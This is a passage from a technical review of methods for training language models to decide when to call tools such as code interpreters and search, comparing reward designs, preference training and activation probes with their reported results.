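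Qwen3-8B's results are harder to interpret. Its score on AIME 2024 fell 10 points as it made fewer calls, which is what one would expect if training had discouraged calls it needed. But that test has only 30 questions, and all eight AIME scores in the table are multiples of 1/30. Averages over eight attempts would rarely produce that, so the scores may come from one attempt per question, in which case the 10-point loss amounts to three questions.

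The DPO experiment's starting point is also in doubt. In the main experiment, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 94.6% on GSM8K with the interpreter and made about 0.6 calls per question. In the DPO experiment, it started at 86.1% with 2.2 calls. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Training raised the score to 89.6%, still below the untrained model's 94.6% in the main experiment. DPO may therefore have partly repaired a problem that a different setup would have avoided.

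### When extra calls cost nothing

The second proposed cause is the outcome-only reward, which sets the penalty for a call in the basic decision rule to zero. Zeng and colleagues point out that a call is then worth making even if it raises the chance of a right answer by only 0.01 percentage points.

The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models with ReTool's recipe and counted their tool calls on AIME questions during training. The seven-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls per question to 6.8 during RL. To set a limit they considered reasonable, the researchers sampled 1,024 attempts at each question from the model before RL, took the largest number of calls in any correct answer, and averaged these numbers across questions. All three models eventually exceeded the limit.

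Exceeding the limit doesn't prove that the extra calls were wasted. The limit reflects what worked for a weaker model, while RL may teach a model to solve harder questions by writing more programs or checking its results. The seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose along with its number of calls, from 10.4% before any of this training to 40.0% on AIME 2024, and from 2.9% to 23.3% on AIME 2025.

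The two explanations are also in tension. If calls lower accuracy on simple questions, an outcome-only reward should discourage them on those questions, because wrong answers lose reward. This seems to have happened with the 32-billion-parameter model. After outcome-only training, it made half as many calls on GSM8K as the original model (0.5 instead of 1.0) and more than twice as many on AIME. The reward fails to discourage a needless call mainly when the model would answer correctly with or without it.

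Other experiments confirm that outcome-only rewards don't always increase calls:

- In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy on image questions stayed near one call per question. Models that had first received rewards for using tools well made three to five, even after those rewards stopped.
- *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models that could crop and enlarge images. Outcome-only training mainly reduced the harm that calls did. Calls increased substantially when the researchers added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool.
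- *PRIOR* (2026) found that whether a model kept using tools during RL depended on its earlier fine-tuning data. The attempts with tool calls that survived RL had more reasoning before each call.

RL seems to amplify whatever tool-calling pattern accompanies right answers at the start of training. In ReTool's recipe, that pattern is writing code. In the AutoCode experiments, standard RL led one mathematics model to use code on most GSM8K questions and another to almost stop using it.

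### A reward that balances accuracy and calls

Zeng and colleagues' second remedy continues RL with a small penalty for tool calls. Many reward designs penalize calls, and this one tries to set the standard by what the model can do. The model attempts each question 32 times, and the correct attempt with the fewest calls serves as an estimate of the best it can do. That attempt receives the full reward of 1. Other correct answers lose 0.05 for each call, up to 16 calls, and wrong answers receive −1.

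If the correct attempt with the fewest calls uses one, it receives a reward of 1, while a correct answer with four calls receives 0.80. A correct answer with 16 calls still receives 0.20, far more than a wrong one, so the model gains nothing by skipping a call it needs. Penalizing extra calls also creates a preference for correct answers with fewer calls, whereas an outcome-only reward scores all correct answers equally.

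The large group makes the estimate more reliable. If a model can solve a question without code in only 5% of attempts, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of including such a solution, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance.

| Model and test | Accuracy, outcome-only | Accuracy, balanced | Calls, outcome-only | Calls, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.4% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 35.8% | 4.5 | 2.3 |
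| 7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 24.2% | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| 32B, GSM8K | 94.1% | 94.9% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9% | 59.2% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7% | 53.3% | 4.1 | 1.7 |

The researchers report that the smaller model made 66.7% fewer calls on average across the three tests, and the larger one made 60.7% fewer. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points in the smaller model and rose by about half a point in the larger. These results are better evidence of overuse under outcome-only training than the rising call counts, because they show that the models could drop most of their calls and do about as well.

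The evidence that the large group matters is weaker. In a further test with groups of 8, 16 and 32, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 4.8, 5.1 and 4.7 calls. The researchers also changed the randomness of sampling each time, so the test can't isolate the effect of group size. All three averages are far above the 1.7 calls in the main result, which suggests that the penalty for calls accounted for most of the reduction, if these runs included it.

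### Can preference training cause underuse?

Knowledge-aware DPO gives the model no examples in which more calls are better. In each training pair, the preferred attempt is correct and makes few calls, so a question that can be solved only with many calls can't supply a pair. Nothing in the training data then stops a preference for fewer calls from spreading to questions that need many. CodeSteer applied DPO to a controller's advice, so its results don't show what happens when DPO changes the answering model's own calls.

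Chen, Dong and Dou (2025) designed the closest alternative, Tool-Light, to reduce both overuse and underuse of tools (*Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*). They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use a code interpreter and a search tool, then applied DPO in two stages. In the first stage, the main rule is to pair the correct attempt with the fewest calls, as the preferred response, with a wrong attempt that made more calls, as the rejected one.

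The model then attempts the questions again, and the rule for building pairs depends on how well it does:

- On questions it now finds easy, a correct attempt with few calls beats the wrong attempt with the most calls.
- On questions it still finds hard, the correct attempt with the longest reasoning beats the wrong attempt with the shortest.

The rule for hard questions is meant to protect necessary calls, but it rewards length rather than calls, so it could also teach the model to write more text. The researchers started from questions the original model had got wrong without tools, so the training provides little information about when to use no tool at all.

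Tool-Light averaged 58.0 across ten sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, compared with 56.6 for Tool-Star, an earlier system trained to use several tools. Its score peaked after two rounds of the later training stage and fell to 54.1 after five. The researchers suggest that useful training pairs ran short and the model began to overfit. Choosing the preferred attempts at random lowered the score to 53.6, so the rules for building pairs mattered.

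It is less clear whether Tool-Light avoids underuse. Chen and colleagues measure underuse with a "necessity" score that compares each answer with those of other systems. The score rises when systems that made more calls were wrong, and falls when systems that made fewer calls were right. It leaves out systems that made more calls and were right, although these cases are the clearest sign of underuse.

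Preference training against irrelevant calls provides more direct evidence of a trade-off. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests for which they had either no tool or only an unsuitable one. When Qwen2.5-7B had only an unsuitable tool, RL that taught it to reason before calling tools raised its rate of invented or unsuitable calls from 54.7% to 100%. The paper then applied DPO with two kinds of pairs. If the right tool was missing, the preferred answer said so. If the tool was available, the preferred answer used it and the rejected one refused. This second kind was meant to keep the model from becoming passive.

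| Qwen2.5-7B | Invented calls, no tool | Wrong calls, unsuitable tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After RL | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| After RL, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After RL and DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

After DPO, the model lost about half of the task reward it had gained from RL, and it still made more bad calls than before RL. Yin and colleagues attribute the lower reward to caution. It could also result from worse calls rather than fewer, since the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

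Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, avoided most of this side effect by adjusting the mix of training examples. They trained two Nvidia models to choose among calling a tool, asking for missing information and saying they couldn't help. One version used supervised fine-tuning, and another used reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a relative of DPO. In half of the RPO data, a correct call was preferred to a faulty one, so the model still trained on making correct calls while it learned when not to call.

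| Model and training | Correct calls when a tool fits | No call when none fits |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary tool data | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, fine-tuned on when not to call | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, RPO | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, ordinary tool data | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, fine-tuned on when not to call | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, RPO | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Fine-tuning made both models call tools too rarely. RPO reduced irrelevant calls more, with a smaller loss in performance and none for the larger model. Ross and colleagues left out questions that a model could answer without a tool, including most arithmetic, so their result applies only to irrelevant calls. To reduce redundant calls, the preference pairs in a comparable method would favor text on questions the model usually gets right unaided and code on questions it usually gets wrong.

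## Rewards that charge for each tool call

Preference training needs pairs of answers to compare, but a reinforcement learning (RL) reward can discourage tool calls directly by penalising each one, as Zeng and colleagues' balanced reward did. How the reward applies the penalty affects which calls the model stops making.

### Subtracting the price or multiplying by it

The simplest design subtracts a fixed price for every call:

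reward = correctness − price × number of calls

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other common design multiplies correctness by an efficiency factor, which is 1 for the fewest calls and falls as the model makes more. The table compares three answers to one question, and its last column uses a factor of 0.5 for three calls.

| Answer | Subtract 0.1 per call | Subtract 0.4 per call | Multiply |
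|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no call | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, three calls | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, no call | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each call subtracts 0.4 from the reward, the correct answer that took three calls scores lower than the wrong one. A designer can prevent this by keeping the penalty small enough that the total for the maximum number of calls is less than the reward for a right answer. Multiplying the reward by a penalty factor instead of subtracting prevents it for any size of penalty, as long as the factor stays above zero.

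Subtracting even a small penalty for each call causes trouble on questions the model can't yet solve. Suppose the model makes four wrong attempts, with zero, one, two and three calls. With a penalty of 0.1 per call, the rewards are 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. GRPO turns these into scores of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 would leave the scores unchanged, because GRPO scales them by the spread of rewards within the group. Training therefore pushes the model away from the tool on the questions where it may need the tool most. If the reward for correctness is instead multiplied by a penalty factor, all four rewards are zero and these attempts don't discourage tool use.

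Multiplying the reward by a penalty factor keeps a correct answer above a wrong one, but it can still favour a less accurate method over a more accurate one. Suppose a model gets a question right 45% of the time in text and 85% of the time with three calls to a code tool. If the factor for three calls is 0.5, the average reward is 0.45 for text and 0.425 for code, so training favours text even though it is 40 percentage points less accurate. Subtracting 0.1 per call would favour code, by 0.55 to 0.45.

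### OTC-PO and the fewest calls that have worked

*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTC-PO (optimal tool call-controlled policy optimisation), which multiplies the correctness reward by an efficiency reward. When the researchers added the two rewards instead, the model earned more by making fewer calls, even when its answers were wrong.

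Their factor depends on *m*, the number of calls in the attempt, and *n*, an estimate of the fewest calls that suffice. In the GRPO version, it simplifies to:

- cos(π*m* ÷ (2*m* + *c*)) if *n* is zero, where *c* is the maximum number of calls allowed
- sin(π*m* ÷ (*m* + *n*)) if *n* is one or more

Nobody knows the true minimum, so the method sets *n* to the fewest calls in any correct attempt at that question so far. With a limit of three calls, a correct answer earns:

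| Fewest calls so far | No call | One call | Two calls | Three calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 2 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.95 |

An extra call reduces the reward slightly on a question that has always taken two calls, and much more on one that the model has answered even once without a tool. The estimate of how many calls a question needs can fall but never rise, so one lucky guess without a tool increases the penalty for every later call on that question.

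One version of the reward also gives points for correct formatting. With this version, a wrong but well-formatted answer gets a higher reward if the model makes fewer calls. This restores some of the pressure that multiplication was meant to remove, but Wang and colleagues consider it acceptable because it saves calls.

The OTC-PO paper compares its method with two systems that use outcome-only rewards, Search-R1 for web-style search and ToRL for Python. The table gives the GRPO results. Natural Questions contains real search queries, and HotpotQA contains questions that require linking several facts.

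| Model and test | Accuracy, outcome-only | Accuracy, OTC-PO | Calls, outcome-only | Calls, OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 31.2% | 36.5% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 39.9% | 44.4% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 34.1% | 36.6% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
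| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |

On the code tests, calls fell by half or more, and where accuracy dropped, it dropped by one question out of 30. The gains on search are harder to attribute to the penalty on tool calls. GRPO training was unstable in these experiments, and OTC-PO delayed its collapse, so the baseline may have been weak. The researchers also changed the search prompt to encourage calls only when necessary.

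PPO, an older and steadier RL method, gives a cleaner comparison. The seven-billion-parameter model's searches on Natural Questions fell by 68%, from 3.3 to 1.0, while its accuracy barely changed (44.9% to 44.6%). The three-billion-parameter model lost 4.8 points of accuracy on the same test, yet OTC-PO reported a 51% rise in its "tool productivity", the ratio of right answers to tool calls. Because this ratio can rise so much while accuracy falls, it is a poor measure of how well the model chose when to search.

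### Keeping accuracy and efficiency apart

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, give each attempt two scores, one for accuracy and one for efficiency. The efficiency score is:

exp(−α × |*N* − *N*\*|)

Here *N* is the number of calls, *N*\* is the fewest in any correct attempt (as in OTC-PO), and α sets how quickly the score falls.

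Training has two stages. The first takes a weighted sum of the two scores and scales it up when the model reaches new combinations of accuracy and efficiency. The second ranks the attempts at each question. One attempt dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Attempts that no other attempt dominates get rank 1, those dominated only by rank 1 attempts get rank 2, and so on. An attempt's training signal depends mainly on its rank. The weighted sum then moves the signal up or down by at most half a point, which can reorder attempts within a rank but can't lift an attempt above those in a better rank.

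With α set to 0.5 and weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for efficiency, the three answers from the first table compare as follows:

| Answer | Accuracy | Efficiency | Rank | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Correct, three calls | 1 | 0.22 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, no call | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The ranking alone can't order the last two attempts, because one is more accurate and the other more efficient. Their order depends on the weights, and with 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for efficiency, the wrong answer would come out ahead. This tie arises only because another attempt succeeded without a call. If every correct attempt had used three calls, *N*\* would be 3, and the wrong answer would score worse on both accuracy and efficiency.

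The weights also mattered in practice. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.5% on MATH500, compared with 80.0% at the preferred weights, while its tool calls fell only from 0.9 to 0.6.

The next table averages the main results over five mathematics tests with Python and two question sets with search.

| Model and tool | Outcome-only RL | OTC-PO | Pareto ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
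| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Python | 47.2%, 2.4 calls | 43.7%, 1.2 calls | 51.6%, 0.8 calls |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Python | 54.1%, 2.4 calls | 51.9%, 1.2 calls | 56.9%, 1.0 calls |
| Qwen2.5-3B, search | 35.8%, 1.6 calls | 40.5%, 1.2 calls | 45.1%, 1.1 calls |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 37.0%, 1.9 calls | 40.5%, 1.0 calls | 47.7%, 0.9 calls |

Pareto ranking gave the best average accuracy with the fewest calls in every row. However, the older methods' scores on AIME and the search tests match those Wang and colleagues published, so Li and colleagues may have copied them instead of retraining the models. If so, differences in training set-up could explain part of Pareto ranking's lead.

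For the smallest model, ranking accounts for only three points of the six-point lead over OTC-PO on MATH500. With ordinary GRPO scores instead of ranking, that model still reached 77.0% with 1.0 calls, compared with 74.0% and 1.3 calls for OTC-PO.

### Choosing examples by which attempts succeed

AKBE, the method that remakes its labels throughout RL, does not penalize tool calls. The model attempts each question 16 times with search and eight times without, and the pattern of successes determines which attempt it learns to imitate. It imitates a success without search even when every attempt with search failed, which can happen when the search results mislead it. This imitation term is added to the ordinary RL objective with a weight of only 0.05.

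Chen and colleagues compared AKBE with their own run of OTC-PO:

| Model and questions | Outcome-only RL | OTC-PO | AKBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, several linked facts | 45.4%, 3.16 calls | 41.3%, 2.06 calls | 46.8%, 2.60 calls |
| Qwen3-4B, one fact | 55.0%, 1.41 calls | 54.9%, 1.02 calls | 55.9%, 1.16 calls |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several linked facts | 43.2%, 3.77 calls | 40.7%, 1.56 calls | 45.2%, 2.94 calls |
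| Qwen2.5-7B, one fact | 54.0%, 1.05 calls | 53.9%, 1.00 calls | 54.6%, 1.00 calls |

OTC-PO lost almost no accuracy on questions that usually need one search, but lost 2.5 to 4.1 points on those that need several. This is consistent with its penalty on tool calls removing necessary searches as well as unnecessary ones. AKBE kept more of the searches and gained accuracy in all four rows.

AKBE can cause the same harm if its examples are out of balance. Without the examples in which only searching worked, Qwen3-4B's searches on linked facts fell to 2.15 and its accuracy fell to 43.6%, below outcome-only RL. An imitation weight above 0.2 also lowered accuracy sharply. A version that used direct preference optimisation, with the least efficient attempts as the rejected examples, collapsed after about 150 steps.

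The test for whether a model needs search is lenient, because the model passes if it answers correctly without search just once in eight attempts. Early in training, 18% of the questions that passed had only one success, so the model was imitating answers to questions it usually gets wrong without search. All the experiments used search, so they don't show how well the method would choose between text and code.

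### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

*ASTRA* (2026), a system for training models on tasks with many steps and tools, combines recall and precision, either of which would make a bad reward alone. If a task has *n* parts with known answers and the model solves *s* of them with *c* calls, recall is *s* ÷ *n* and precision is *s* ÷ *c*. The reward is their harmonic mean, 2*s* ÷ (*n* + *c*), leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

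| Attempt at a four-part task | Recall | Precision | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves four parts with four calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solves four parts with 12 calls | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Solves one part with one call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

With recall alone, the eight wasted calls in the second row don't lower the reward, so nothing would stop interactions from growing. With precision alone, a model that stops after one successful call scores as well as one that finishes the task with no wasted calls, and better than one that finishes with one wasted call. With the combined reward, another call raises the expected reward whenever its chance of solving another part exceeds half the current reward, which is 20% in the last row.

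This reward teaches the model to use tool calls sparingly rather than to choose between text and a tool. ASTRA filtered out questions whose intermediate steps needed no tool, so the training data gives the model little chance to learn when text is enough.

Some designers have done the opposite and paid models for making calls. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, the study of models that crop and enlarge images, offers a way to see what such a bonus buys. It splits the accuracy difference between having the tool and not having it into four parts:

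- Call gain comes from questions that the model fails without the tool and gets right after a call.
- Call harm comes from questions that it solves without the tool and gets wrong after a call.
- Schema gain comes from failures that turn into successes when the tool is available but the model doesn't call it.
- Schema harm comes from successes that turn into failures in the same situation.

The net effect is the two gains minus the two harms. The call gain and the call harm each depend on how many questions of that kind there are, how often the model calls the tool on them, and how often the call has that result. A bonus for calls makes the model call the tool more often on both kinds of question, so it increases both helpful and harmful calls unless the calls themselves improve. In the experiments, the extra calls brought no lasting improvement on the hard questions.

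The bonus addressed a real problem, which was that outcome-only training had left one model calling the tool too rarely on some questions. The researchers examined 100 questions that the model failed both before and after training without making a call, and judged that it should have called the tool on 82 of them. In 99 other failures, the model did call the tool, but it cropped the wrong region in 52 and cropped the right region but still answered wrongly in 37. More calls might help with the first group of failures, but the model would have to make better calls to fix the second.

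Penalizing or rewarding tool calls can't prevent schema harm, because it occurs even when the model makes no call. Before RL, showing the two models the tool's description while forbidding its use lowered their accuracy by 5.8 and 13.0 points.

### When a price removes calls the model needs

The main objection to penalizing tool calls is that the model may stop using the tool before it learns to use it well. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 45% of the time in text and 50% of the time with one call to a code tool, but could reach 90% with practice at writing code. OTC-PO multiplies the reward by 0.81 when the model makes one call, so the average reward is 0.41 with code and 0.45 with text. Training then shifts the model towards text, so it gets less practice with code and may never reach 90% accuracy, which would raise the average reward to 0.73.

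The clearest evidence of this danger comes from Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026). *CARE-PO* reports training three Qwen3.5 models with OTC-PO, using web search, Python and other tools. In the 27-billion-parameter model, calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300. A longer run also ended with no calls, and the model's success rate in training fell as the calls did. The two smaller models did not collapse. The largest model's higher learning rate may have contributed to its collapse, but the researchers' own method stayed stable at the same rate.

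Such a collapse is hard to reverse, because GRPO can't compare text with a tool that no attempt uses.

*AdaTIR* (2026), which adjusts its training for difficulty, reports that OTC-PO lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14.2%. This comparison adds less than it seems to, because 14.2% is also the relative size of the drop from 23.3% to 20.0% in the original AIME results, a difference of one question.

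Much of the disagreement about a remedy is over how to estimate the number of calls that is enough. Li and colleagues argue that an estimate taken from the model's own attempts is stable, because it changes only when a correct attempt uses fewer calls, which soon becomes rare. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, because it can fall but never rise, even if the attempt that lowered it was a lucky guess.

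Ye and colleagues instead fix a budget for each task before training. A language model reduces a known successful solution to its essential calls and lists the evidence they must find. The cost of an attempt is then:

cost = calls ÷ budget + share of the evidence not found

Exact repeats of a call count twice. A correct answer earns 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − cost)), where γ sets how steeply the reward falls as the cost rises. A wrong answer can earn partial credit for evidence, but it always earns less than a correct one.

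In a task with a budget of three calls, a correct answer that uses all three and finds all the evidence has a cost of 1 and earns 1. A correct answer with no calls also has a cost of 1, because it finds no evidence, and it also earns 1. A wrong answer with no calls earns nothing. Guessing therefore no longer earns more than research, which removes much of the pressure to skip calls.

The same feature could encourage a model to overuse tools. With γ at 1, finding all the evidence in two calls earns 1.16, more than answering correctly from memory. The training tasks came from solutions with at least five calls, so questions that a model could answer without a tool were probably rare. On ordinary arithmetic, this reward could lead a model to call a tool for answers it already knows.

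The researchers also add the known successful solution to every group of attempts so that GRPO always has a success to compare against. If the model's own attempts all fail without finding evidence, this solution raises the group's average reward, and training pushes the model away from the failed attempts.

*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) penalizes models that work with images for each tool call that doesn't lead towards needed evidence. Its mathematical analysis shows that a necessary retry can still be worthwhile under this scheme, assuming that each retry has an independent chance of success.

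CARE-PO's results suggest that a better-designed penalty for tool calls reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Developers can use a tag in the prompt to choose a high or low penalty per call without retraining the model. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that take many steps, the high-penalty setting raised the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate from 51.3% to 57.4% and cut its calls from 10.7 to 5.2. OTC-PO, measured before its collapse, reached 52.1% with 5.6 calls.

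With the high penalty per call, the nine-billion-parameter model maintained its success rate on GAIA while making 59% fewer calls. More than half of that reduction came from attempts that had previously run to the limit of 20 calls, almost all of which had failed. But a language model used to label the calls classified 21% of those removed as necessary. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where most questions need only two linked facts and there are fewer unnecessary calls to remove, the same model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 70.4% with the low penalty and to 63.2% with the high one.

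## Reading the need for a tool from hidden states

A probe predicts from a model's activations whether the model needs a tool, and other software can then act on the prediction. This doesn't change the model, whereas penalising tool calls during training does, and can make it call tools too rarely. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun and colleagues report that their probe cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

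The paper's title goes further and implies that models know which questions need a tool but fail to act on that knowledge. A probe can be useful whether or not this is true, so the practical results and the claim about knowledge need separate evidence.

### Three reasons to need a tool

Sun and colleagues built their own benchmark, When2Tool, because existing tests mostly assume that every task needs a tool. It has 18 environments, each with one type of task and simulated tools that the model has to call correctly. They cover three reasons for needing help:

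- Computation: the numbers may be too large. An easy task is 20 + 20, and a hard one multiplies an 11-digit number by a 12-digit one.
- Knowledge: the model may not have learned the fact. An easy task asks for the capital of France. A hard one asks for the "coolant class" of Taskforce Nimbus-73, which the researchers invented.
- Execution: the procedure may have too many steps to trace. An easy task asks what `print(2+3)` outputs. A hard one starts at 27, halves even numbers, triples odd numbers and adds one, and asks how many steps it takes to reach 1 (111).

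The 2,700 test tasks divide evenly into easy, medium and hard. The researchers tested four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, along with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Without tools, the six models averaged 69% on easy tasks, 54% on medium ones and 16% on hard ones.

The difficulty levels are the same for every model, so a model may need a tool even on an easy task. The paper cites Qwen3-1.7B's 864 calls on 750 easy tasks as a sign of overuse, but that model solved only 37% of easy tasks without help. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of overuse because it made 1,482 calls on the same tasks, although it could solve about 75% of them without help.

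### What prompts could control

With a neutral prompt, the models averaged 1.3 tool calls per task on the 2,250 tasks that don't require a chain of dependent steps. The paper describes this as more than one call per task, but Qwen3-4B (0.94) and Qwen3-14B (0.98) averaged slightly less than one.

The researchers then tried prompts that discouraged tool calls, with and without an instruction to first reason about whether a tool was needed. The table gives average changes from the neutral prompt. The last two columns give the accuracy lost, in points, divided by the number of calls saved per task.

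| Instruction | Accuracy | Calls per task | Cost per saved call, easy | Cost per saved call, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools only if necessary | −1.0 | −0.06 | 3.5 | 44.4 |
| Tools are expensive, use sparingly | −8.4 | −0.46 | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| Use sparingly, and reason first | −19.7 | −1.00 | 8.8 | 34.7 |
| Do not use tools | −28.7 | −0.71 | 25.2 | 60.4 |

Asking the model to make only necessary calls changed almost nothing. Stronger wording reduced calls, but it also removed them from hard tasks, where each call removed lowered accuracy far more. A prompt also gives the developer only a few fixed settings and no way to aim for a particular number of calls.

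The averages hide large differences between models. The instruction to use tools sparingly lowered accuracy by 16 to 19 points in the three smaller Qwen models and by less than one point in Qwen3-32B. Both Llama models made over 20% fewer calls and became slightly more accurate.

When the Llama models reasoned first, they wrote that they intended to call a tool but almost never produced a valid call. Under the neutral prompt, this lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Because the models failed at writing the call, the drop is weak evidence of how well they judged the need for a tool. With reasoning, Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer calls, and its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

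A model may also mostly decide whether to call a tool before it starts reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that a probe could predict the decision from the model's activations before the model had written any reasoning, and that altering those activations changed the decision.

### Training the probe

To make the labels, Sun and colleagues had each model answer 900 training tasks without tools. They labeled a task 0 if the model solved it and 1 if it failed. The probe therefore estimates need rather than utility, since the labels don't depend on whether the tool would have helped.

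The probe is a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which is the model's activations just before it writes its first word. The input combines the values from every layer, giving 94,720 numbers for Qwen3-4B. Training takes seconds on an ordinary processor. The model has to process the prompt anyway, so using the probe adds less than a millisecond per task.

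On the test tasks, the probes reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task the model fails than to a randomly chosen task it solves. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The probe for Qwen3-14B ranked about 96 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

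AUROC measures only how well the probes rank tasks. To route a question, the system also needs a cut-off. With the researchers' cut-off, the probes classified 85% to 89% of tasks correctly.

### An opening sentence and a threshold

In Probe&Prefill, the prediction determines the first sentence of the model's answer:

1. The model processes the prompt, and the probe turns the hidden state into a score between 0 and 1.
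2. If the score is below a threshold, the software starts the answer with "I can solve this directly without using a tool."
3. Otherwise, it starts the answer with "I need to use a tool for this question."
4. The model continues from that sentence and can still go against it.

Suppose the probe gives a two-digit multiplication a score of 0.2 and a twelve-digit one a score of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.1, both answers begin with the sentence about needing a tool. At 0.5, only the second does. Raising the threshold therefore reduces calls, although one passage in the paper has the direction reversed. The results for Qwen3-4B show the trade-off:

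| Threshold | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 89.2% | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 91.1% | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 90.4% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 88.5% | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 74.7% | 0.29 |

At 0.3, the model made 19% fewer calls than without the prefill and was more accurate.

A developer has to choose the probe's threshold by testing, because its scores aren't direct estimates of the model's chance of failing alone. Sun and colleagues halve the probe's raw output before converting it to a score, which pulls scores towards 0.5. Suppose the tool is always right, a right answer is worth 1 and each call carries a penalty of 0.10. Under the basic decision rule, the system should in principle call the tool whenever the model's chance of failing alone exceeds 10%. But a threshold of 0.1 on the probe's scale corresponds to a probability of about 1% without the halving.

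### The trade-off in each model

The headline figures are averages over six models at a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Accuracy, probe | Calls per task, neutral prompt | Calls per task, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | 1.07 | 0.51 |
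| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | 1.65 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | 1.95 | 1.28 |

The probe lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points for each call it saved, compared with 18.4 points for the instruction to use tools sparingly. On hard tasks, the drops were 3.4 points for the probe and 31.5 for the instruction, which suggests that the probe was much better at keeping necessary calls.

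The probe's predictions explain little of the Llama results. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 88.3% and 89.2% at every threshold and made nearly the same number of tool calls (1.32 per task at 0.1 and 1.25 at 0.9). The choice of opening sentence hardly mattered, so most of the model's gain must come from having one at all. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 69.2% even at 0.1, where the probe recommends the tool most often. For this model, the plain instruction to use tools sparingly worked better than the probe, giving 81.4% accuracy with 1.27 calls per task.

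The main result also holds without the Llama models. The four Qwen models made 39% fewer calls on average and lost 1.5 points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost 4.0 points at 0.5, but at 0.3 it was as accurate as when it was instructed to use tools sparingly (about 93%) and made 22% fewer calls.

Sun and colleagues also tried a stricter version that forces the model to begin either a tool call or a final answer. It restored control over the Llama models' calls but lowered accuracy in most of the Qwen tests. For Qwen3-4B at 0.5, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 81.7%. They attribute the gentler version's advantage to the model's freedom to override wrong predictions. But a model forced to start with its final answer also can't reason in text first, which could explain much of the loss.

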